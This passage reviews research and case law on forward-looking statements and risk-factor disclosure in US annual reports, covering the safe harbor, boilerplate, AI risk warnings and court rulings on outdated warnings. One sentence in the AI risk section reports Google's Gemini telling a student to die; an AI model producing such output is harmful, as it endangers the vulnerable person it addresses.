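In April 1997 the SEC reported that companies were reluctant to publish significantly more forward-looking information. Some were waiting to see how courts would interpret the safe harbor, and others feared suits in state courts, where it might not apply. Some said a complete list of warnings would be cumbersome and might "water down" their disclosures. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that companies were using "even more boilerplate" and that lawyers were overworking the Act's requirements. Two and a half years after the Act, Rosen concluded that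 the Act had "wholly failed" to encourage more disclosure.

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the 1995 Act, significantly more of them issued earnings or sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts also rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits had discouraged them from forecasting. Forecast errors did not change significantly, so the extra protection apparently did not make companies more careless or optimistic.

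Newswise (1998) summarized an earlier draft, which covered 547 companies and 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Most of the increase in forecasts came from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news. Forecasts also became more detailed, especially at computer and software companies. The researchers thought managers felt safer giving details such as narrower ranges for expected earnings. This is evidence that liability had made forecasts rarer and less specific.

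Both accounts may be right. The SEC's staff relied on conversations with companies and lawyers and on routine reviews of filings from all kinds of businesses, whereas Johnson and colleagues chose three industries where they could measure the change directly. They also compared companies with different litigation risk, which makes it less likely that the booming market of 1996 explains the whole increase.

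However, reducing liability does not always lead companies to issue more forecasts. De la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin (2020), in *Protecting Forward Looking Statements*, cite a 2019 study by Naughton and colleagues that found companies issued fewer voluntary forecasts after their litigation risk fell. Managers sometimes publish bad news early to avoid a lawsuit later, and they have less reason to do so when lawsuits are less likely. Robinson, Skinner and Wang conclude from the wider literature that lower litigation risk can both encourage and discourage forecasts, and that the stronger effect depends on the circumstances.

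### Warnings at companies with more to fear

Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies with higher litigation risk published more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year and wrote it more readably. This is nearly the opposite of what we should see if liability by itself produces boilerplate, because these companies should then have the most generic warnings.

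Their 2014 version extends the analysis to 2010. They estimated each company's chance of facing a securities class action from its size, share returns, trading volume and similar data. In the riskiest tenth of companies the average chance was about 13% a year, while the median company's was 0.7%. They drew a random sample of 181 companies that had been in the riskiest tenth at least once between 1996 and 2004, and another of 112 that had never ranked above the sixth tenth. To see how much each company repeated itself, they compared the three-word sequences in successive years' risk factors:

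- resemblance = sequences found in both texts ÷ sequences found in either text

"A strike could hurt sales" and "A strike could hurt profits" have two sequences in common out of four, so their resemblance is 0.5.

The median resemblance between a company's risk factors and its own earlier text was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk companies. Between two different companies, the median was only 0.01, so even the high-risk group reused much of its own text. The median high-risk company published 265 words of risk factors in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The low-risk median stayed below 600 words until the SEC made risk factors compulsory in late 2005.

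While disclosure was voluntary, high-risk companies also had lower Fog scores for their risk factors than low-risk companies did. A generally clearer style is unlikely to explain this, because their MD&As had higher scores. They seem to have taken particular care over the text that could protect them in court.

The differences between high-risk and low-risk companies shrank after the mandate. Low-risk companies wrote much more, and their text became easier to read. The gap in repetition disappeared once Nelson and Pritchard excluded the transition year, 2005, from their statistical analysis. The improvement in updating was partly temporary, though. Low-risk companies rewrote heavily to comply with the new rule, but the similarity between each year's text and the previous year's quickly returned to its earlier level. High-risk companies still wrote more than low-risk ones.

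Informativeness followed a similar pattern. In the voluntary period, longer risk factors predicted more volatile share prices over the following year at high-risk companies, as one would expect if the extra text described real dangers, but not at low-risk companies. After the mandate, this difference between the two groups was no longer significant. Neither repetition nor the Fog score helped predict volatility in either group.

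These results count against the simple claim that liability produces boilerplate. They make sense if companies were responding to the safe harbor, which protects them only if courts consider their warnings meaningful and matters most to those most likely to be sued. But the study cannot show how the same liability would have affected warnings without that protection. Cazier, McMullin and Treu tested the separate question of whether judges and regulators reward specific warnings.

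The comparison has other weaknesses. Companies that attract lawsuits tend to be larger and faster-growing, so they may have more risks to describe and more changes to report. Nelson and Pritchard adjusted for size, growth and the same qualities in each company's MD&A, which helps but cannot remove every difference. They also did not measure specificity, and a company could lengthen and revise its disclosure without adding specifics such as a supplier's name.

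One finding does support the complaint about length. High-risk companies added warnings when their litigation risk rose, but companies did not remove them when it fell. Keeping an old warning has almost no downside, while deleting it could look like a mistake if the risk later materialized. Nelson and Pritchard expected companies to drop only obviously irrelevant warnings, such as those about the Year 2000 computer problem. If litigation risk rises and falls repeatedly, this habit makes risk factors longer over time.

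### Lists of forward-looking words

The safe harbor also requires companies to identify their forward-looking statements, and many do so with a list of keywords. In a typical example, Parlex, an electronics company, wrote in its 2003 annual report that words such as "believe", "anticipate", "expect" and "will" were meant to identify forward-looking statements, and that not every such statement would contain one of them.

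De la Parra and colleagues searched 132,303 annual reports from 1996 to 2017 for these lists and found that the share with one rose from 13% to 91%. Companies were more likely to include a list if they operated in circuits with more liberal judges, published earnings guidance, or faced uncertainty from losses, research spending or large acquisitions. They also copied others in their industry, but only during the first seven years. Among companies that changed their practice just once, no measure of litigation risk explained the switch. Fear of lawsuits and imitation therefore each seem to explain part of the spread.

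De la Parra and colleagues argue that the lists are not mere boilerplate. Companies did not converge on a standard number of words, and their choices varied with their circumstances. For example, companies with volatile share prices tended to avoid words associated with numerical forecasts.

The lists of keywords that companies use to identify forward-looking statements can tell readers very little. Nelson and Pritchard compiled 40 entries from such lists and counted how often companies used them in their MD&As. Forms of "will", "may" and "can" made up 39% of the total, and readers already know that a sentence with "will" in it is probably about the future. Companies still have a good legal reason to include a list. Courts have refused protection to statements that companies failed to identify as forward-looking, and in Slayton the Second Circuit accepted a keyword list as identification.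 A company can meet this requirement with the same sentence every year, but it can lose the safe harbor if it reuses its warnings after its circumstances have changed.

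## Risk factors in US annual reports since 2005

In late 2005, the SEC added Item 1A to the annual report, Form 10-K, requiring most public companies to describe the most significant factors that make them risky. Companies must also update the list in their quarterly reports when necessary. Before this rule, the SEC had required risk factors only in documents offering new securities to investors, but companies at high risk of lawsuits were already publishing long lists of warnings to qualify for the safe harbor.

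The SEC tried to prevent boilerplate from the start. Under its rule, as Oxford Law Blogs (2022) summarizes it, companies should put each risk under a heading that adequately describes it and avoid risks that could apply to any company. But companies don't have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it could cost, or rank their risks by likelihood, and they can list as many risks as they like. A retailer with a 50% chance of losing its main supplier and one with a 1% chance can both write, "The loss of a key supplier could harm our business."

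### What filled the annual report

Dyer and colleagues studied annual reports from 1996 to 2013, a period that includes years before and after the new rule. The median report doubled in length, while the number of boilerplate words roughly tripled, as did the number of words in sentences carried over from the year before. The number of words in sentences repeated within the same report rose from about 800 to about 3,300. Specificity fell almost every year. After controlling for company size, debt, losses, industry and complexity, Dyer and colleagues found that reports lost about 0.7 names and figures per 1,000 words each year, or about 12 over the whole period, compared with a median of 51.

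These trends also appeared among companies that were in the sample throughout, so a change in the kinds of companies on the stock market doesn't explain them. The trends remained when the researchers controlled for litigation risk, which is evidence against the idea that companies wrote more only because their own risk of being sued had risen. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that fear of lawsuits grew at all companies at once.

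To find out what the extra words were about, the researchers used a topic model, a program that groups words into subjects without being given a list of subjects. Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, relies on the fact that words about the same subject tend to appear in the same documents. It estimates two things:

- how often each word appears in each topic ("actuarial" is much more common in text about pensions than "derivative" is)
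- what share of each report belongs to each topic

If a report has 40,000 words and the model assigns 1.5% of it to pensions, the report has about 600 words on pensions, wherever they appear.

Researchers have to choose how many topics the model uses. Dyer and colleagues tried between 10 and 400 and found that the model's fit to reports outside its training data improved little beyond 150. They also asked assistants to find the intruder in sets of six words, five of which belonged to the same topic. In the set "debt, loan, facility, term, inventory, revolving", the intruder is "inventory". The assistants identified the intruder more often when the model had 150 topics than when it had 200 or 250.

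Of the 150 topics, fair-value accounting grew by about 4,300 words in the median report, internal controls by 2,200 and risk factors by 2,100. Customer accounts, the topic with the next largest increase, grew by fewer than 600. No other topic shrank enough to offset these additions.

The medians below show that the three topics have different faults. The last row covers all text outside the researchers' category for compliance with SEC and accounting rules.

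| Topic | Boilerplate | Stickiness | Repeated within the report | Names and figures per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 0.6% | 14 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 12.9% | 26 |
| Fair value | 36% | 84% | 2.7% | 19 |
| All non-compliance text | 23% | 65% | 4.9% | 54 |

Risk factors contain only slightly more stock phrases than ordinary text, and companies hardly ever repeat them word for word elsewhere in the report. They stand out because they mention so few specifics and change so little from year to year. The paragraph that the researchers' procedure picked as most representative warns that the company depends on its key employees and that "there can be no assurance" it will keep them. That warning could apply to almost any employer, although the procedure favors standardized paragraphs.

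### Why new rules are the likely cause

The amount of risk-factor text grew slowly until 2004, jumped in 2005 and then grew slowly again. Text on internal controls jumped when companies first had to report on them under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and text on fair value jumped when a new accounting standard took effect. The median length of internal-control text fell from 3,900 words in 2006 to about 2,100, coinciding with a change in auditing standards that let auditors combine two reports into one. Fear of lawsuits could explain this pattern only if it had risen sharply over a different subject each time a new rule took effect.

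For comparison, Dyer and colleagues applied the same topic model to 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States. They found almost no text on risk factors or internal controls, either before or after the US rules changed. These companies were also less exposed to American lawsuits, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the courts. The timing of the jumps is better evidence for separating the two, because US companies could be sued both before and after 2005.

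The rule most affected companies with the least to report. Dyer and colleagues ranked companies by how much their share prices fluctuated. The riskiest fifth already had a lot of risk-factor text before 2005 and added relatively little. The safest fifth added much more, and their text was less specific, harder to read and more boilerplate than the riskiest fifth's. This fits Nelson and Pritchard's finding that low-risk companies wrote little until they had to.

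In fair-value disclosure, by contrast, companies with the most intangible assets, such as brands and patents, added more than twice as much text as those with the fewest, and the two groups' text did not differ consistently in quality. A company with few assets to value has little to write about under a fair-value rule, but every company has some risks to describe. New content requirements therefore seem most likely to produce generic text when they oblige companies with little to say to write something anyway.

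### Evidence that investors learned from risk factors

Vague text can still inform investors if riskier companies write more of it. Campbell and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures*, using annual reports filed between 2005 and 2009. They counted risk-related words in Item 1A and sorted them into financial, legal, tax, other economy-wide and other company-specific risks. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it. The subjects also matched, so a company with high legal risk, for instance, gave more of its section to legal risk.

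Campbell and colleagues then separated news from what investors already expected. Their model predicted how much risk text each company would publish and explained about 80% of the variation. They treated the rest as a surprise. When a company published more risk text than expected, investors judged its shares to be riskier. After the researchers accounted for this higher risk, they found a narrower bid-ask spread. This is the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen it when they suspect that some traders know more than they do, so a narrower gap suggests that the disclosures had distributed information more evenly.

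Kravet and Muslu (2013) used a shorter list of 20 risk words, which they drew up after reading 100 annual reports. They found that when a company increased the risk text in its filing, its share price fluctuated more and trading was heavier around and after the filing. Like Campbell and colleagues, they measured the quantity of risk disclosure, not its precision.

Hope and colleagues found that more specific risk sections were followed by larger price movements and better assessments by analysts, which shows that wording matters as well as quantity. They also found that companies wrote less specifically when they had more to lose from revealing information to competitors. Vague risk factors can therefore be a way to keep secrets from rivals, and a company would have this motive even if nobody could sue it.

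Market tests that Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog also suggest that risk factors inform investors. Of the three growing topics, only risk factors seemed to do so, and they also helped predict how closely a share would later move with the market. The published 2017 article doesn't include these tests, so they deserve less weight than the rest of the study. Still, the result is plausible, because much of the text on fair value and internal controls describes rules and procedures that investors already know, while a list of risks at least reflects a view of the future.

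### Evidence that the section became less useful

Most of this research used data from before the 2008 financial crisis or just after it. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, compared filings from 2006 to 2008 with filings from 2009 to 2014. In the earlier period, share, option and bond prices all reacted to unexpected risk disclosures, which confirms the older findings. The reactions were significantly weaker in all three markets in the later period.

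The two groups of studies therefore don't contradict each other. Risk factors seem to have been informative in the first years of the mandate and less so afterward. The change is harder to explain. Beatty and colleagues separated new, repeated and discontinued disclosures, and found that the decline came from the new ones and, in the option and bond markets, also from the discontinued ones. Because investors learned less even from risks that had never appeared in a company's filings before, the reprinting of old risks doesn't seem to explain the decline.

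They also tested risk factors against companies' later risk of bankruptcy, as estimated by the Altman Z-score. The score combines several financial ratios, most of which come entirely from the company's accounts, though one uses the market value of its shares. The association between a company's risk disclosures and its future Z-score also weakened significantly after the crisis. Investors' inattention is unlikely to explain all of this, because share prices affect only part of the score. The disclosures had probably become a worse guide to companies' real risks.

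This before-and-after comparison has limits, however. Investors were unusually nervous in 2008, so they may have reacted more strongly than usual to any mention of danger. The crisis also affected every company, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

Disclosures can lose their value when companies make them whether or not they apply. Cybersecurity is an example. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that companies that warned about cyberattacks were more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure.

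Suppose that 10 out of 100 companies will suffer a serious breach. At first, 8 of those 10 warn about hackers, and so do 9 of the other 90. An investor who sees a warning can conclude that the chance of a breach is 8 in 17, or 47%. Then all 100 companies include the warning, and the chance given a warning falls to 10%. The warning became uninformative because other companies added it, and the companies that warned from the beginning may not have changed a word. If so, any measure of their own text, such as specificity or stickiness, would be the same as before.

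### Information in changes to the text

Inattention may still explain part of the weaker market reactions. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared each company's filings with its earlier ones for 1995 to 2014. Buying shares in companies that had changed their text little and betting against those that had changed it a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, more than standard models would predict. Changes to the risk-factor section were among the most informative.

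If investors had absorbed these changes when the filings appeared, prices would have adjusted then and the strategy would not have worked. A weak reaction on the filing date is therefore poor evidence that a filing contains nothing new. But Cohen and colleagues' figures pool two decades, so they don't show whether risk factors remained as informative after the crisis as before it.

*Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* tracks the individual risks that companies add and delete instead of counting all the risk words in a filing. It finds that companies that made more changes had a lower variance risk premium, which is roughly the extra amount investors pay for protection against uncertain swings in share prices. It also finds that tracking individual risks revealed something that word counts did not.

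The findings probably differ because the studies cover different periods and use different measures. When companies first had to write a risk section, its length was very informative to investors because companies facing greater risks wrote more. Length became a weaker signal as companies facing little risk added similar warnings. Deliberate changes to the descriptions of particular risks can still be informative, at least to readers who compare each filing with the last. It even helps these readers when most of the text is repeated from year to year, because the few real changes are easier to find.

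### Copying during the Covid-19 pandemic

The pandemic provided an unusually good test of copying. No company could reprint a Covid-19 risk factor from its 2018 filing, so similar wording in early 2020 had to come from other companies, shared advisers or older warnings about epidemics. Over the next three years, governments imposed and lifted lockdowns and vaccines arrived, so a company that wrote about its own situation would have had to revise its text repeatedly.

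At first, many companies just added the virus to an existing list of risks. *The Spread of Covid-19 Disclosure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) found that 59% of Covid-19 disclosures between January and May 2020 were disclaimers attached to forward-looking statements, the most common form. These disclaimers typically named the outbreak among the things that could cause results to differ from forecasts. Some companies were slower, such as National Beverage, the maker of La Croix sparkling water, which had not mentioned Covid-19 in any financial disclosure by May 29.

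In *Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and two other law professors examine the risk factors that 3,000 companies published in quarterly and annual reports from January 2020 to the end of 2023. In a passage quoted by the law firm Allen Matkins, they report "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures on a range of measures. The resulting boilerplate was slow to change, even when the facts had changed. They conclude that companies write individual disclosures only when doing so brings some benefit beyond satisfying the SEC's general requirements.

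This result is better explained by convenience than by careful legal strategy. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the safe harbor in the Harman case, a company can lose its protection if its warnings are outdated, so a company that wanted to minimize its legal risk would have kept its Covid-19 text current. Copying the first disclosers could still have been partly defensive, since no company wants to be the only one among its competitors to omit a warning. The pandemic filings show that companies copy each other, but not how much less they would have copied if nobody could sue them.

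The Allen Matkins post proposes that the SEC publish a list of standard risks, such as competition and natural disasters, so that companies could refer to the ones that apply instead of copying them into their filings. The filings would then need to cover only risks that are not on the list and company-specific details, such as a factory built on an active earthquake fault. The SEC has not adopted the idea.

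### AI as a new risk factor

Warnings about AI are now spreading through annual reports in much the same way. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies. The share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a count in which the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

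In the 2024 reports, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the SEC's campaign against "AI washing" (exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI) may partly explain this. If so, liability has made companies more reluctant to boast about AI than to warn about it. There may also be a simpler explanation: a company can face risks from AI without using it, as when a regional bank worries about AI-generated fraud.

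To see what the warnings contained, the researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies' reports for 2024. They were the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time and only as a risk. Most of the warnings concerned new laws, lawsuits and competition. Broad, hypothetical language was common in all three groups. Meta, for example, wrote that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and gave no assurance that AI would benefit its business. The largest technology companies tended to blame possible harms on other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in building it.

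Some companies were more informative. Cognizant, an information technology company, said it might have to pay for complex tests of security, accuracy and bias, which could reduce its profit margins. An investment fund run by Blackstone said that neither its manager nor the companies it invests in could fully check how AI systems turn inputs into outputs. None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses caused by AI, its environmental harms or its dangerous capabilities.

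Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues judged AI warnings to be generic after reading a small sample, and did not measure boilerplate systematically. They also suspect that fear of liability discourages companies from admitting the technical limitations of their AI, but they did not test this.

These warnings can also be checked against what went wrong later. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to sort AI incidents and the risk factors of the companies involved into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the company had published filings both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. In 44.5%, it disclosed it both times, and in only 5% did the disclosure first appear after the incident.

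Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. In November 2024, for instance, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk before the event and did not add it to its next filing.

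Such an omission may not be a violation, because Item 1A concerns risks that matter to investors, and Turkish newspapers' loss of readers may never cost Alphabet anything. A match may also be uninformative, since almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which would have covered many other incidents equally well. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its disclosure to mention the particular product, technology or harm involved, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. General warnings may still have some value to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand.

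## How courts and the SEC treat generic risk warnings

Congress and the SEC have both told companies to avoid boilerplate warnings. But federal judges decide whether a company's warnings are good enough for the safe harbor, and SEC staff decide which annual reports to criticize. If both groups accept generic text, companies have little legal reason to write anything better.

Cazier, McMullin and Treu found in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* that longer and vaguer risk sections did better in court. They also found that sections worded like those of other companies in the industry drew slightly fewer complaints from the SEC.

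### Why judges accept or reject warnings

The researchers read rulings from 1996 to 2015 on motions to dismiss, in which a company asks a judge to end a lawsuit before discovery begins. In 409 of these rulings, the judge ruled explicitly on the company's warnings, approving them in 264 and rejecting them in 145. When the judge rejected the warnings, the odds of dismissal were about 86% lower, after adjusting for differences between the companies. The table counts the reasons judges gave, and some judges gave more than one.

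| Reason for approving | Times | Reason for rejecting | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned of risks that could change results, as the law requires | 94 | Left out a material risk | 51 |
| Specific or tailored to the company | 57 | Left out facts, which made the warnings misleading | 46 |
| Covered the risk that occurred | 56 | No warnings accompanied the forecast | 35 |
| No clear explanation | 47 | Too vague or generic | 35 |
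| Long or numerous | 30 | The "risk" was already happening | 20 |
| Similar to text that earlier courts had approved | 13 | Other | 12 |
| Other | 12 | | |

Judges cited specificity in 57 approvals and 35 rejections. But their most common reason for rejecting a warning was that it omitted a risk, which broad warnings are less likely to do. For example, "Disruption at our plants could hurt sales" covers a strike, a flood and a fire, while a warning about a strike in Dayton covers only the strike.

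Some judges also seem to have used shortcuts. One called Motorola's risk factors "extensive and specific" and noted that they ran to more than eight pages. Another approved Fusion-io's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language the Ninth Circuit had accepted before.

### Longer and vaguer sections did better

For their statistical analysis, Cazier, McMullin and Treu used 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015, after the SEC had made risk sections compulsory. They compared each company's section with that of its closest competitor, the company in the same industry whose description of its business covered the most similar topics:

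- length = ln(words in the company's section ÷ words in the competitor's)
- non-specificity = competitor's names and figures per 1,000 words − the company's

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The third measure was a standardization score, based on phrases common in the industry. The table shows how the chance of an unfavorable verdict differed between a company a quarter of the way up each scale and one three-quarters of the way up.

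| Measure | Judge rejects the warnings | SEC criticizes the risk section |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −7.6 percentage points | No clear relationship |
| Non-specificity | −13.7 points | No clear relationship |
| Standardization | No clear relationship | −0.5 points |

In the lawsuits, the increase in length was from a section 31% shorter than the competitor's to one 63% longer. The drop in specificity was about 12 names and figures per 1,000 words. Missing names of people, places and organizations mattered more than missing figures.

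The exact sizes of the court effects are uncertain because they come from a version of the analysis that also controls for the topics each company discussed. The main version omits these controls because so many variables can overfit a small sample. The effects of length and non-specificity were in the same direction without them.

The SEC analysis covered more than 33,000 annual reports, about 5% of which drew a letter criticizing the risk factors. Standardized wording had a small effect, and only when the phrases were common in the company's own industry. SEC reviewers specialize by industry, so they may not notice a section that looks like the others they review.

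When SEC reviewers do comment on risk factors, they usually ask for more disclosure. In a random sample of 200 letters, 84 comments asked for more specific information about a risk, 83 asked for an explanation, 57 asked the company to add a risk, and only seven asked it to remove one. The securities-law blog Free Writings (2018) took the study as a sign that long, generic risk factors may persist unless the SEC enforces its own guidance more consistently.

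### Whether vagueness itself wins cases

Cazier, McMullin and Treu warn that the relationship may not be causal. Companies with generic risk sections may have had better lawyers, or their warnings may have been better in ways the scores don't measure.

The same pattern could also result from which lawsuits investors choose to file. If specific warnings discourage weak lawsuits, companies sued despite having them would face unusually strong claims and lose more often, even if judges ignored specificity. Another problem is that the researchers scored the whole risk section, while a judge looks mainly at the warnings relevant to the disputed forecast.

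The study is therefore good evidence that generic text did not hurt companies in court, but weaker evidence that a company could improve its chances there by deleting details. Companies do seem to have learned from the rulings. The 2021 version of the study found that after a judge approved a company's risk language, other companies in its industry borrowed that language more often. Rulings on risk factors also led those companies to lengthen their own risk factor sections. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC comments, which it can use to estimate a client's chance of receiving an SEC comment letter.

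### Litigation risk and the leaning of the courts

Many companies say that lawsuits make them disclose too much. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reports that companies told the SEC their risk sections had grown because these disclosures deter opportunistic suits. A partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton compared risk factors to "a free insurance policy". New York City's comptroller, speaking for investors, answered that "liability drives reliability". Both sides had something to gain, since the companies wanted new safe harbors and the investors wanted to keep their right to sue.

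A more neutral test needs changes in litigation risk that companies do not control. In *Essays on Risk Factor Disclosures*, Marwaha (2023) used the membership of the federal appeals courts. Companies cannot choose when judges retire or who replaces them. The measure, which Huang and colleagues developed in 2019, is the probability that Democratic presidents appointed most of the judges on a randomly chosen panel of three. For a court with 12 judges, the probability is 24% if Democratic presidents appointed four of them and 76% if they appointed eight. The test relies on the assumption that panels with a majority of Democratic appointees are less friendly to companies.

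Marwaha matched these probabilities to 19,762 annual reports for 2009 to 2018 by the state of each company's headquarters. In circuits with more liberal courts, risk sections had longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary for their length. The effects on vocabulary were stronger at companies performing poorly, which are more likely to attract lawsuits. The main results also held after adjustment for lasting differences between states, so the concentration of technology companies in California doesn't fully explain them.

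But the effects were tiny. Going from the 24% court to the 76% court in the example would add about 0.7 words to an average sentence of 34. The estimates are also probably less certain than they look. A new judge affects every company in a circuit at once, but Marwaha calculated the margins of error as if companies were independent of each other. And the party of the president who appointed a judge is only a rough guide to how that judge will rule on a securities case.

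The study also measured complexity rather than boilerplate, and a section with a more varied vocabulary might just be more specific. Marwaha found that a more varied vocabulary went with wider bid-ask spreads after filing, a sign that some investors knew more than others. But sentence length, the measure that responded most to the courts, had no such link.

Nelson and Pritchard had found nearly the opposite for the years before the SEC made risk factors compulsory, when companies at higher risk of lawsuits wrote more readable warnings. That difference shrank afterward, and Marwaha's results also held with a measure of risk that, like Nelson and Pritchard's, used companies' own characteristics. The change in period therefore probably explains more of the disagreement than the way each study measured risk. Together, the studies suggest that litigation risk can improve warnings when companies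 write them voluntarily, but may make them slightly more complicated when the warnings are mandatory.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

Some lawsuits challenge generic warnings that a company has failed to update. In spring 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers collect users' private data since 2015. It estimated that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of people. Investors who later sued alleged that executives received a warning in an internal memo that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest", and decided to keep quiet.

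Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned in its annual report of what could happen "if" someone breached its security. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet referred to those risk factors and said they had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October, and Alphabet's share price fell.

The Ninth Circuit let investors sue over the two quarterly reports in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). It held that a warning about what "could" happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing, but the court answered that a fix did not undo three years of exposure at a company whose business relies on trust. The court rejected the claims over ten other statements. It also restated the rule that investors generally cannot sue over vague optimism, which they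 know how to discount, so a vague warning can expose a company to more liability than vague optimism does.

Investors brought a similar suit against Facebook, *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.*, objecting that its 2016 annual report presented the misuse of users' data by outsiders as purely hypothetical, although the research firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let that claim proceed. It rejected claims over broader warnings, such as the risk that people might stop seeing Facebook's products as "useful, reliable, and trustworthy", because those had nothing to do with Cambridge Analytica. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without ruling on the merits.

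Appeals courts have continued to disagree. Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* describes a 2025 ruling in which the Second Circuit allowed a suit against the exercise-bike maker Peloton to proceed. Peloton had warned that it might have excess inventory and need to sell it at a discount, when both had allegedly already happened.

In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit went further in a case against Funko, a toymaker that had warned of possible inventory and computer problems that it allegedly already had. The court held that the safe harbor did not cover these warnings, because a warning about the future also implies that the problem has not yet occurred. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) predicted controversy over the idea that leaving out a past event can turn a forward-looking warning into a statement about the present. SIFMA, a securities industry group,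 filed a brief when Funko sought a rehearing (*Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko*, SIFMA, 2026). The court amended its opinion in September (*Constr. Laborers Pension Trust v. Funko Inc*, Ninth Circuit, 2026).

The Sixth Circuit disagrees. *A Disclaimer for Your Risk Factors* (Ervine, 2026) describes a case in which a company warned that losing any of its ten largest clients would hurt revenue but did not disclose that some of them were considering leaving. The court held that a reasonable investor learns nothing about the present from such a warning.

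### Updates, disclaimers and half-specific warnings

Companies can respond to these rulings by updating their warnings. After the Alphabet decision, Cooley (2021) advised companies to review their risk factors regularly. Morrison & Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* told them not to report "no material changes" if a disclosed risk had since materialized.

But Morrison & Foerster also suggested a disclaimer that describing a risk does not mean the risk hasn't already materialized. In 2026 the law firm Gibson Dunn recommended similar wording for the start of the risk section. Ervine quotes this wording and calls it "universally applicable". Wording that suits every company is boilerplate, and if courts accept it, companies will have less reason to update the warnings below it. Courts may not accept it, since the D.C. Circuit gave Harman little credit for its generic statements.

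Alphabet's warning was already general, so vaguer wording would not obviously have helped. Only very broad warnings, like Facebook's about trust, seem to avoid liability, because no particular event contradicts them. They are also less likely to protect a forecast. In April 2026, a New York federal court dismissed a suit against the database company MongoDB because its warnings named its main product, Atlas, and explained what could slow customers' use of it.

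Specific warnings can also create legal risk if they are incomplete. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, had warned that a shift toward cheaper products would reduce its profit margins. Another New York federal judge agreed in February 2026 that this was not boilerplate, but let investors sue because Hesai had not disclosed how much the margins differed. Katten also cites a court's example of a company that warns that the price of its main input "may rise above $5". Investors could reasonably conclude that the price is now below $5, whereas "input prices may rise" implies much less.

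These cases give companies a reason to keep their warnings current and complete, but a company that can't or won't disclose all the relevant facts may be safer with a generic warning. The cases are also exceptions. Katten notes that a federal judge observed in 2024 that courts relatively rarely uphold fraud claims that challenge the text of a risk warning.

### Saying nothing after Macquarie

A company can also leave a subject out. This became safer in some circuits after the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that Rule 10b-5(b) does not cover pure omissions. The Second Circuit had previously let investors sue when a company left out something an SEC rule required, while the Ninth Circuit had not.

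Moab argued that silence on a required topic misleads investors, who know that companies must disclose every known trend and so will assume there is nothing to report. The Court replied that this reasoning would treat every omission of a required fact as a half-truth.

The table applies the decision to a company that has just discovered a serious security flaw.

| What the company writes | Investor suit under Rule 10b-5(b) | Other consequences |
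|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | No claim, unless the silence makes another statement misleading | The SEC can act if its rules required disclosure, and forecasts lose a possible warning |
| "A breach could harm our business" | Possible half-truth, depending on the circuit | The warning may be too generic or outdated to protect a forecast |
| A full account of the flaw | Little to attack if it is accurate and complete | Customers, competitors and regulators learn of the flaw |

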